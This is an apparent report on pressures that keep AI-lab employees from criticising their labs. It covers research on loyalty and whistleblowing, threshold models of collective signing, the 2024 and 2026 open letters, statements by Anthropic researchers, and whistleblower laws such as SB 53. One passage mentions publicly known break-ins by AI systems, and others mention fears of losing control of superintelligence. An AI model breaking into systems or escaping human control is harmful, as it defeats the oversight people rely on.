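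Perhaps the most distinctive pressure against public criticism at a lab is the belief that a worse company would otherwise win. Coxon found this belief at Anthropic, according to Vesti.az's *Они действительно боятся того, что создают*. Someone who holds it will think that a statement that weakens the lab also makes the world more dangerous. But staff at several labs can believe that theirs is the most responsible, and at most one group can be right.

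### Loyalty and fairness in whistleblowing

An employee considering reporting wrongdoing may want to be both loyal to her colleagues and fair to everyone else. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) ran five online studies of how people weigh these values.

In one study, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Average willingness also fell with closeness to the offender, from 5.32 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 4.27 for a close relative.

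To test whether values affect willingness, the researchers asked 142 people to write short essays arguing either that justice matters more than loyalty or the reverse, then asked them about the same offences.

| Offender | After writing in favour of fairness | After writing in favour of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Stranger** | 5.48 | 5.37 |
| **Acquaintance** | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| **Friend** | 4.65 | 3.96 |
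| **Family member** | 4.44 | 3.56 |

The essays made a large difference to how people would treat friends and family but almost none to how they would treat a stranger. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people, the overall gap shrank from 0.51 points to 0.37.

They also asked 135 people to recall a time when someone they knew had done something wrong. Of the 61 asked about a time they had reported it, 44 gave fairness as a reason and 14 gave loyalty. Of the 74 asked about a time they hadn't, 4 gave fairness and 36 gave loyalty. In the remaining study, 157 online workers wrote about fairness or loyalty among workers and then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by somebody else. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to report it (4.36, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty).

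Everyone in the essay experiments wrote in favour of either loyalty or fairness, so the results can't show whether thinking about loyalty discouraged people from reporting or thinking about fairness encouraged them. The offenders were also individuals, not organisations. Still, the results for friends suggest that Ruth would find it easier to report rushed tests at a lab where she knew nobody.

The same researchers, Dungan, Young and Waytz, later studied what people had done in real jobs. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019) analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, 3,770 of whom had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year. Of these, 1,764 reported it to somebody who could act, and 1,312 told nobody. Most of the others told only friends, relatives or co-workers.

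The survey measured loyalty by asking how much people would worry about harming their colleagues or their agency's reputation, or about seeming disloyal. Each extra point on this four-point scale was associated with 12% lower odds of having reported the problem. Each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for people outside the agency was associated with 32% higher odds. The loyalty result was only borderline significant after controlling for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Fear of reprisals did not predict who had reported.

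Loyalty also did not predict whether whistleblowers reported inside their agency or outside it. Those who thought their agency was fair, or who had been taught how to report, were more likely to report inside. So the survey doesn't support the idea that loyal employees tell their managers what they won't tell outsiders. But only 359 people had reported outside, and 272 of them had also reported inside. "Outside" included unions, law enforcement and government watchdogs as well as the press, so the result may not apply to newspaper interviews.

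A smaller study in the same paper suggests that people don't recognise how much loyalty affects them. The researchers asked 150 American workers which of 14 factors would best predict whether somebody at their organisation would report wrongdoing. The workers ranked loyalty eleventh, although it was one of only two factors that predicted their own willingness to report. A lab employee might therefore think she stays silent because she fears her managers, when loyalty to her friends is the bigger reason.

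### When attachment makes people dissent

The psychologist Dominic Packer argued in 2008 that strong attachment to a group can produce criticism as well as conformity. In his normative conflict model, strongly attached members object when they see a gap between how their group behaves and how it should behave, because they want the group to improve. If they see no gap, they conform. Weakly attached members who see a gap drift away. This is close to Hirschman's theory, but Packer specifies what has to trigger the objection.

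Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the model in four studies. In one, they asked students to think about the harm a drinking culture could do at their university. The students who identified most with the university were the most willing to object.

Dahling and Gutworth tested the model at work by asking 102 students with jobs how often they bent or broke rules to solve a problem or help a customer. Overall, attachment to the employer had almost no relation to rule-breaking. But among students who thought the employer's rules were bad, the more attached ones broke them more often. The interaction between attachment and disapproval of the rules explained only about 5% of the differences in rule-breaking, and disapproval alone was a much better predictor.

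In *Voices of Loyal Members*, Jung and Choi (2025) combine Packer's model with Hirschman's. Among the 455 South Korean military cadets they studied, those who identified more with their institution spoke up more. Speaking up was associated with better appraisals from supervisors only among cadets who identified strongly. Jung and Choi also suggest why emotional commitment did not predict voice in the study by Burris, Detert and Chiaburu. Someone may like an employer only while it treats them well, but someone who identifies with it may feel ashamed when it fails and want to put things right.

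Students objecting to other students and cadets speaking to officers are using internal voice. Packer seems to have found that strongly identified members criticize their group less when another group is present, judging by the subtitle of his paper *On not airing our dirty laundry*, which appears in a publication list from the Group Processes Lab.

Both effects make sense if attachment simply makes people care more about what happens to their group. From the lab's point of view, it is worth Ruth's while to speak if

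p × H > D

where p is the chance that speaking fixes the problem, H is what the fix is worth to the lab and its mission, and D is the damage that speaking does to them. The more attached she is, the more this comparison matters to her. In the table, H is 10.

| What Ruth could do | p × H | D | Effect on the lab | Stronger attachment makes her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write a memo while managers still listen (p = 30%)** | 3 | 1 | +2 | More likely to do it |
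| **Give an interview with the same chance of success** | 3 | 5 | −2 | Less likely |
| **Write a memo after managers stop listening (p = 5%)** | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Less likely |
| **Give an interview when legislators are ready to act (p = 80%)** | 8 | 5 | +3 | More likely |
| **Give that interview when it would also help a worse rival** | 8 | 9 | −1 | Less likely |

Attachment should therefore keep Ruth from speaking publicly while she thinks the lab is basically right or that its managers will listen. It should push her to speak publicly if she thinks that the lab is betraying its purpose, that nobody inside will fix the problem and that outsiders can. The presence of a rival she distrusts can reverse her decision to speak, even if the problem hasn't changed.

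The answer also depends on which group Ruth has in mind. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) describe whistleblowing as a conflict between loyalties to narrower and wider groups, and suggest that reminding employees of the wider groups may make reporting easier. If Ruth thinks of herself mainly as a safety researcher, damage to one company's reputation matters less to her.

Lab employees can sometimes set aside the rivalry between their companies. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic against pressure from the US Department of War. They accused the department of trying to divide the companies and called for "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Having a common opponent probably made this easier, whereas the same employees would have to trust one another without a common opponent to agree to slow down.

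### Zarkesh's account of his own judgement

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, partly because he believed that the world would be better off if people who understood the dangers of advanced AI built it. In his letter, he traces where he thinks this belief led:

1. Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. People who care about the world therefore have a reason to keep it ahead.
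3. Compromises on safety become easier to justify if they keep it ahead.
4. The justification depends on distrusting competitors, so staff have a reason to go on distrusting them.

Zarkesh's evidence for the third step is the change in Anthropic's strategy. He says the company was at first unsure whether to work on more capable models at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong a reason the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

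In the fourth step, belief in a mission can lead people to resist evidence against it. If a competitor turns out to be more responsible than an Anthropic researcher thought, she has less reason to help Anthropic race against it, which casts doubt on her own work. Zarkesh writes that the possibility of a more responsible competitor became harder to dismiss as competitors came to share Anthropic's concerns. Fortune reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, for example, has called the race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favours binding rules on the pace of development.

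Zarkesh's letter is better evidence about what employees believe than about what they hide. He writes that he didn't recognise the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, even though he had begun to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that he had described the culture as a kind of hive mind while he worked there. He had noticed the conformity, but not that distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies. Someone in this position might have no criticism to withhold. In Ruth's inequality, H would look small to her because she underestimates the problem, and D would look large because she fears the rival.

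Anthropic employees' distrust of OpenAI may be justified even if they have a motive for it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and OpenAI later broke its promise of computing power to its own safety team. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. Those decisions are evidence against the idea that its staff will justify anything to stay ahead.

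His main example of misplaced distrust involves OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs usually keep secret. Zarkesh calls this an act of good faith that could help the companies agree on a pace of development, and according to IT之家 he criticises Amodei for giving it only one sentence in an essay. But he also admits that OpenAI may expect to benefit from limits based on this measure, so a generous reading and a suspicious one could both be partly right. An employee who wants to check her own bias could write down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn her trust.

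The letter looks like the loyal dissent that Packer described. Zarkesh praises Amodei's motives and judges the company by the mission it set itself. *Redefining Loyalty*, a 2026 paper about political dissenters, notes that groups are more likely to reject selfish or unjustified dissent, so this approach may also have given him a better hearing. But he published the letter only after leaving, as the theory of silence would predict, although Packer's model doesn't require dissenters to leave first.

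### Comparing people who leave with people who stay

Employees can also stay attached to a lab after they resign. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who also left Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Global News reported. He said he was proud of his work there. In a later note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he explained that he had wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly" before a period of quiet. Affection for his colleagues may have softened his criticism, or he may have had no more specific accusation to make.

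People who leave are an unusual sample, because those who still believe firmly in the mission are more likely to stay. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic. IT之家 reports that hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere made him surer that he had been right to resign. Those people may have corrected his bias, but they may also have influenced him as his former colleagues had, and someone who has given up a job at a leading lab has a reason to want the decision to be right.

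Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he replied to Coxon. His reply, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was a general warning of the kind that Anthropic's leaders also give, so even a strongly attached employee could have made it without feeling disloyal. His remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is harder for the theory of silence to explain, because it criticises his own lab's readiness. It fits Packer's model if Hubinger identifies strongly with Anthropic's mission, but nobody has published a measurement of that for him or any of his colleagues.

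## Ways to speak while still employed

When Hubinger and Marks spoke in September 2026, Coxon had just resigned and explained why, so neither of them had to go first. Each statement after his made the next one less conspicuous. Employees who want to criticise a lab while still working there can create the same effect by finding other people to sign a letter with them.

### How one missing signature can keep everyone quiet

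*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) covers situations in which people decide whether to act partly by seeing how many others already have. Its main example is a riot, which is safer to join once it is large because the police can't arrest everyone. Other examples are striking, voting and leaving a boring lecture. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

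Suppose ten researchers at Ruth's lab privately agree with an open letter asking for longer safety tests. One would sign it alone, another would sign once one person had, a third once two had, and so on up to the most cautious, who would sign only after the other nine. Once the first researcher signs, the others follow one by one until all ten have signed.

If the researcher who needed one name leaves and the replacement needs two, only the boldest researcher signs the letter, because everyone else needs at least two names before signing. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

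| Names already on the letter | Researchers willing to sign, original group | Researchers willing to sign, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 2 | 1 |
| **2** | 3 | 3 |
| **5** | 6 | 6 |
| **9** | 10 | 10 |

Granovetter's own example had 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, and a similar change to one person reduced the riot from 100 people to one. The general rule is

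r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone who is willing to join at that level has already joined.

A journalist who saw the single signature would probably conclude that only one of the lab's ten researchers was unhappy. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference. The two groups of researchers hold almost the same opinions, and their results differ because of one gap in the sequence. Even if all ten researchers needed only one companion, nobody would sign, because each would be waiting for someone else to sign first.

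In the changed group, signing could stop at either one signature or ten. If all ten names were already on the letter, everybody would have enough co-signers and nobody would want to withdraw. An organiser could therefore collect signatures in private and promise to publish only if all ten people signed, so nobody would have to be the second to sign publicly. The researchers would have to trust the organiser, though, since a manager who found an unfinished list would learn who had been willing to sign.

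### Where thresholds come from

An employee's threshold, the number of others who must sign before they will, depends on what they gain by signing and what they risk. Suppose Ruth thinks managers would punish two signatories, chosen more or less at random. Signing is worth 10 points to her, and she would lose 100 if punished. If n people sign, including Ruth, her expected loss is 200/n, so she signs only if n is more than 20, which means she needs at least twenty others. A new colleague who has not reached the vesting cliff might lose 300 points if punished, so he would need at least sixty others.

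Granovetter similarly predicted that teachers without tenure would need to see more colleagues strike before they joined. At a lab, junior staff and people waiting for a visa might also need to see many signatures before adding their own. Former employees need fewer, at least if the company can't cancel their shares, so they can provide the early signatures that current staff are waiting for.

If managers can punish every signer a little, the arithmetic overstates how much each new signature protects the others. Managers can't easily dismiss a thousand people, but they can stop inviting all twenty members of a safety team to release meetings.

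The economist Timur Kuran applied thresholds to people who hide their political opinions. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* defines such a threshold as the minimum number of visible dissidents that would lead someone to reveal their own dissent. If nine of Ruth's colleagues agree with her but have told nobody, none of them counts toward her threshold. She may think she is alone, and each of them may think the same.

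A long list of names can also mislead people in the other direction, by suggesting more agreement than exists. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes information cascades, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what many others have done. If some researchers sign mainly because their team leader has, a thousand signatures represent fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

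### "A Right to Warn" in June 2024

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, most of them former employees. Of the five who still worked at a frontier lab, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, signed by name.

| | Gave their names | Stayed anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| **Current OpenAI employees** | 0 | 4 |
| **Former OpenAI employees** | 5 | 2 |
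| **Current Google DeepMind employees** | 1 | 0 |
| **Former Google DeepMind employees** | 1 | 0 |

The four serving OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, even though seven former colleagues also signed it and three well-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. Anonymity let the four take part, but it did little to protect colleagues who were deciding whether to sign. Those colleagues could see that somebody at OpenAI agreed, but not whether it was a respected team leader or a new engineer.

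The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements against criticising them over risks, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They should set up a process, verifiably anonymous, for taking concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should let current and former staff raise those concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
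4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a good anonymous process for raising concerns existed, employees should try it first. Until then, the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

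OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Platformer. It also had a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously. But a company hotline is only part of what the signatories wanted under their second principle, because they also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns with people the company did not employ.

### "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026

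Two years later, far more employees signed by name. An early version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 signatories, and by September Nolan put the total above 1,300. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

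In the statement, AI staff didn't accuse any company of wrongdoing, ask any company to change its testing or mention how employers treat critics. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

| | "A Right to Warn" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 13 | 1,171, later more than 1,300 |
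| **Main request to** | AI companies | The US government |
| **Request** | Let staff criticise companies and report risks | Help build tools for slowing development |
| **Criticism of employers** | Yes | No |
| **Company leaders' part** | OpenAI defended its record | Several leaders signed, and two companies endorsed the letter |

Some signatories went further in their own comments. According to the site, they wrote 76 comments in a personal capacity, about one for every fifteen signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival required coordination to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

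The short statement and the optional comments suit people who differ in how much they will say publicly. An engineer who would never write Gao's comment could sign the same moderate statement as Gao, and a signatory could add a stronger opinion without persuading a thousand colleagues to accept it. But a reader who sees only the number of signatures can't tell how many signatories share the stronger opinions.

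Schulman also said he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Two writers had the same aim when they argued in 2025 for public statements from lab employees. Before the letter, a researcher at Meta might have suspected that people at OpenAI shared her worry. Afterwards, they could look up each other's names.

### Whether a letter that managers sign is voice

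Hirschman's definition of voice includes petitions to managers, appeals to a higher authority and attempts to rouse public opinion. "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to a government to help change conduct that the signatories considered dangerous, so it fits this definition.

But employees who appeal to a higher authority usually bypass their managers, and these employees had their managers' support. When a company endorses a request and its staff sign it, the signatures are partly lobbying for the company. We can't tell from them whether the same people would sign something their chief executive opposed. OpenAI's staff opposed their board in November 2023, but they did so to bring back their chief executive.

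Anthropic has since repeated the request in its own name. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company mentioned that some senior leaders and many employees had signed, and said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible". An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore asking for something her employer also wanted. Google and Meta were not among the two official endorsers that Stan named, so their employees who signed may have gone further than their companies' positions.

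Employees could still use the letter to put pressure on managers. If a lab that endorsed it later lobbied against a law on the pace of development, its employees could point to the text and their leaders' signatures. They would then be criticising the company by its own stated standard, and employees who are strongly attached to their company seem most willing to express this kind of dissent.

### What Hubinger and Marks said

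The statements of September 2026 are a better test of whether employees are silent, because Hubinger and Marks were supporting someone who had accused their employer of acting irresponsibly. In the text quoted by Axios, besides his estimate of the danger, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. He gave the probability as his personal opinion but used "we" when writing about the missing plan, so readers could easily think he was describing the work he leads.

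According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites the BBC, he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about what might happen if the technology began to improve itself.

Marks opened his thread by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic. Writing about the whole industry, he said that developers keep going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. He wrote that existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. The plan, as far as he saw one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align the current ones.

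Marks also wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the intention behind the July letter, which he had signed. The letter asked only for the tools to slow development if necessary. If Marks is right about his fellow signatories, many of them publicly supported a milder request than they wanted to make. In this report's terms, that is partial silence, though it may also have been a sensible compromise to win more signatures.

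Marks wrote that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction, so he praised a resignation thread while explaining why he was not resigning. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) similarly inferred from Hubinger's reply that he still found the case for staying good enough, and was saying so without pretending that the problem was under control.

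Anthropic's public response did not contradict Hubinger or Marks. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* said the company had "always been transparent" that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. No penalty against either employee is publicly known. That is encouraging for colleagues who fear dismissal, but the two could still have faced less visible consequences, such as a missed promotion or a more guarded manager.

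These two examples may also be a poor guide for other employees. Hubinger and Marks lead research teams, so they would be hard to replace. The company was about to list its shares, and punishing its safety leaders for sounding an alarm would have drawn more attention to the alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people suspected the company welcomed the alarm. Hubinger's post struck some as a communications disaster and others as calculated fear marketing. A junior engineer who criticised the sales team's promises to customers might be treated worse.

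### Danger, criticism and facts

Employees can make at least three kinds of public statement, and their managers have different reasons to object to each.

| Kind of statement | What Ruth might say | Why managers might object | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is dangerous** | "These systems could kill everyone" | It may alarm customers | Treat it as an informed opinion |
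| **My employer is wrong** | "My lab should not release models after three weeks of testing" | It questions their decisions | Ask the lab to justify its schedule |
| **This happened** | "My lab released a model before my team finished its tests" | It may reveal confidential information | Check it, and perhaps order the lab to act |

The easiest thing for an employee of a frontier lab to say is that AI is dangerous, because so many leaders, including directors and chief executives, have already said it. Amodei had told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". In the same week as Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment.

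Criticising an employer is harder. No serving OpenAI employee put their name to the 2024 letter, which centred on such criticism, while more than a thousand people signed the 2026 letter, which contained none. Hubinger came closest to criticising his employer when he said that Anthropic had no plan for its central problem, but he added in the same sentence that the company was trying its best. His remark also applied to every other lab, since none is known to have solved the problem.

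Neither he nor Marks revealed a confidential incident. The break-ins by AI systems that Marks mentioned were already public. Perhaps his most informative disclosure was that his senior colleagues worry more and that many of his colleagues want to slow down. Outsiders could not have learned this from published research, but in saying it he exposed no trade secret and accused nobody of breaking a rule.

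Disclosing a fact is probably the riskiest choice. In June 2024, Platformer noted that OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, for leaking that April. One dismissal can't show how labs treat disclosures in general, and a company may have a good reason to dismiss someone who shares confidential material. But it shows why an employee who has seen what happened to Hubinger and Marks might still be afraid to publish a test result.

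Many lab employees now say in public that AI is dangerous, so it is too broad to call them silent. Far fewer serving employees criticise their own lab under their own names, and there are hardly any public examples of serving employees revealing specific safety failures. General warnings are the least useful of these to a regulator, criticism of the employee's own lab is more useful, and disclosures of specific failures are the most useful.

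### Reporting to someone who can investigate

Besides telling her manager or a newspaper, an employee who has a fact to disclose can report it to certain officials, and some laws protect such reports. These officials can ask for documents, question staff and keep the details confidential. The report counts as public voice because it goes outside the company, though the public may never hear about it. This is often a better route than the press for an employee who wants somebody independent to know about a danger without giving rivals a trade secret.

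The main routes cover different people and different concerns.

| | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | All employees for violations of the act, but only certain safety staff for other dangers | Violations, and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can investigate | In force since January 2026 |
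| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US)** | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| **EU whistleblowing rules** | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company channels and public authorities, and the public under strict conditions | In force, with the AI Act added from August 2026 |
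| **Company policies** | Mainly the company's own staff | Breaches of law or of company policy, and often other concerns | Managers, hotlines, designated officers and sometimes directors | In use, but companies can revise them |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) matters most for now because Anthropic, OpenAI and much of Google's AI work are in California. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. It also requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols, so employees can compare what they see at work with a written standard.

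The act's protections depend on an employee's job. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects all employees who report a violation of it. It protects those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute considers the definition of "covered employees" ambiguous.

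Ruth tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is probably a covered employee. An engineer who trains models and notices the same danger may not be. Both can report the lab if it has broken the act, while only Ruth can count on protection if she reports something dangerous but legal. The engineer could tell Ruth and hope that she reports it, which works only if he knows her and she agrees with him.

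Contractors are worse off than employees, since the bill was changed to remove them from its whistleblower protections (California Legislature analysis). Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. This could matter at labs that hire outside specialists to test their models, because those specialists may see failures before most employees do.

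*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) summarises the act's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could endanger about 50 lives or cause $1 billion in damage. Human extinction would meet that standard, but the company's activities must also present a "specific and substantial danger", in the wording Plural Policy reproduces from the official digest, and this is harder to show. An employee who thinks the whole AI race will end in disaster is describing a danger that is substantial but not specific. It would be much easier to report a test showing that an unreleased model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

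A covered employee who meets this standard can report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and her confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop her. She can also report to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting process, give whoever reports a concern monthly updates, and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Companies must also tell all their employees about these rights.

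The updates and summaries could help with a common problem in internal voice, which is that when Ruth complains in a meeting, her managers can thank her and do nothing. Under SB 53 she should at least learn each month what they have done about a formal report, and the directors should hear about it even if the head of research doesn't want them to. Despite its title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the act for the secure channel and the notices.

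No law can fully protect an employee's anonymity. If only four people saw a test result, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it has a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it, and a better chance if one of the four has been complaining all month. The employee could reduce this risk by waiting until more people have seen the result, but the model might be released in the meantime.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award her attorney's fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden of proof matters because managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for raising a concern.

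#### The federal proposal

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would fill several gaps in California's law by applying across the United States, covering contractors, and protecting people who report dangers even if managing risk isn't their job. An engineer outside the safety team could tell a federal regulator that his lab had failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if no law forbade what the lab was doing. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to make people give up these rights.

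The AI whistleblower protections under discussion in Congress were still a proposal in August 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to expand them, citing OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

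Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages people who still work there. Her case also shows how narrow the existing law is. California's rule about catastrophic risks would probably not cover a concern about child safety in a consumer product, because the harm, however serious, is not the kind the rule describes.

Congress might also weaken employees' existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the final text overrode SB 53's employment rules without replacing them, Ruth could lose some of her protection for making a report, even if a regulator gained more power to act on it. The bill could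 override state rules on AI models without overriding those on employment, so the effect on employees will depend on its exact wording.

#### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wider range of people than SB 53, including contractors, former workers and job applicants. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act extended this protection to reports of breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. Employees can report to their company or to public authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has a confidential reporting tool.

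European law also goes further towards protecting disclosures to the press. An employee who speaks publicly keeps her protection if she has already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She can also go straight to the public if she has good reason to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The 2024 signatories proposed a similar order of steps.

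The employee must still be reporting a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that skipped an important safety test might be breaking it. An employee who thinks the act is too weak has no breach to report. The rules also help few of the people discussed here, because most frontier researchers work in the United States or Britain.

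The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers Google DeepMind's London staff. It protects certain reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken a law. Reports to an employer or an official regulator qualify for protection more easily than reports to a newspaper. The Act was not written with extinction in mind, so an employee who gave a general warning about AI could not be sure of being protected.

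#### Company policies

Employees can use the labs' own policies to raise concerns that no law covers. In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and it runs the anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, updated the same month, let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that officer.

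A good internal reporting policy lets employees report broken company commitments as well as illegal conduct. If Anthropic had committed to running a test and skipped it, an employee could report that without proving that anyone was in danger. But the company writes the policy, chooses who reads the reports and can change the commitments. Employees who believe the commitments are too weak would have no violation to report if managers had kept them.

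Internal reports also don't reach legislators or rival labs, though they may persuade a board to delay a release. If every lab had an excellent hotline, each board might know about its own lab's failures while governments still believed the industry was doing well.

### What the law leaves unprotected

The laws protect an employee who knows of a specific violation or danger and reports it to someone who can investigate. They protect her much less if she tells the public that she thinks her company is taking too much risk. SB 53 would treat Ruth quite differently depending on what she said.

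| What Ruth wants to say | Does SB 53 protect her if she tells the attorney general? | Does it protect her if she tells a newspaper? |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab broke the safety plan it must follow** | Yes | No |
| **An unfinished test suggests that the new model could help someone make a biological weapon** | Probably, if she has good grounds | No |
| **Three weeks is too short to test any new model** | Probably not, unless she can connect it to a specific danger | No |
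| **The race to superintelligence is reckless** | No | No |

The First Amendment doesn't protect employees here, because it restricts the government, not private employers. California law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. That might protect someone who signs a letter to the government, but it is less clear that it would protect someone who gives an interview about one company's test schedule.

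Legislators have reasons for drawing the line here. An official can check whether a lab skipped a test, but no investigation can settle whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%. Employers also have a fair interest in choosing who speaks for them. If the law protected every criticism, an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could give an interview about AI risk and then claim the dismissal was retaliation.

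These reasons are weaker in an industry where the worst dangers may be legal. The 2024 signatories objected that governments had not yet regulated many of the risks they feared. AI employees may be trying to tell legislators what the rules should be, and they are most useful before those rules exist.

SB 53 grants some of what the 2024 letter asked for. Large labs must now have an anonymous internal reporting process, and some employees can report dangers that aren't illegal. But the process need not include an independent organisation, and the act doesn't require companies to tolerate public criticism. In 2026, Sayidali and her co-authors wrote that employees were still saying they could not speak freely.

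Companies could close much of the gap themselves by promising in writing not to punish employees for giving their opinions about risk, including risk from the company itself, or about the company more generally. The promise could exclude trade secrets and personal abuse. Managers might object that it would encourage careless interviews, but two of Anthropic's research leaders have already said that AI could kill everyone. Junior staff would mainly learn from a written promise whether the same tolerance applies to them.

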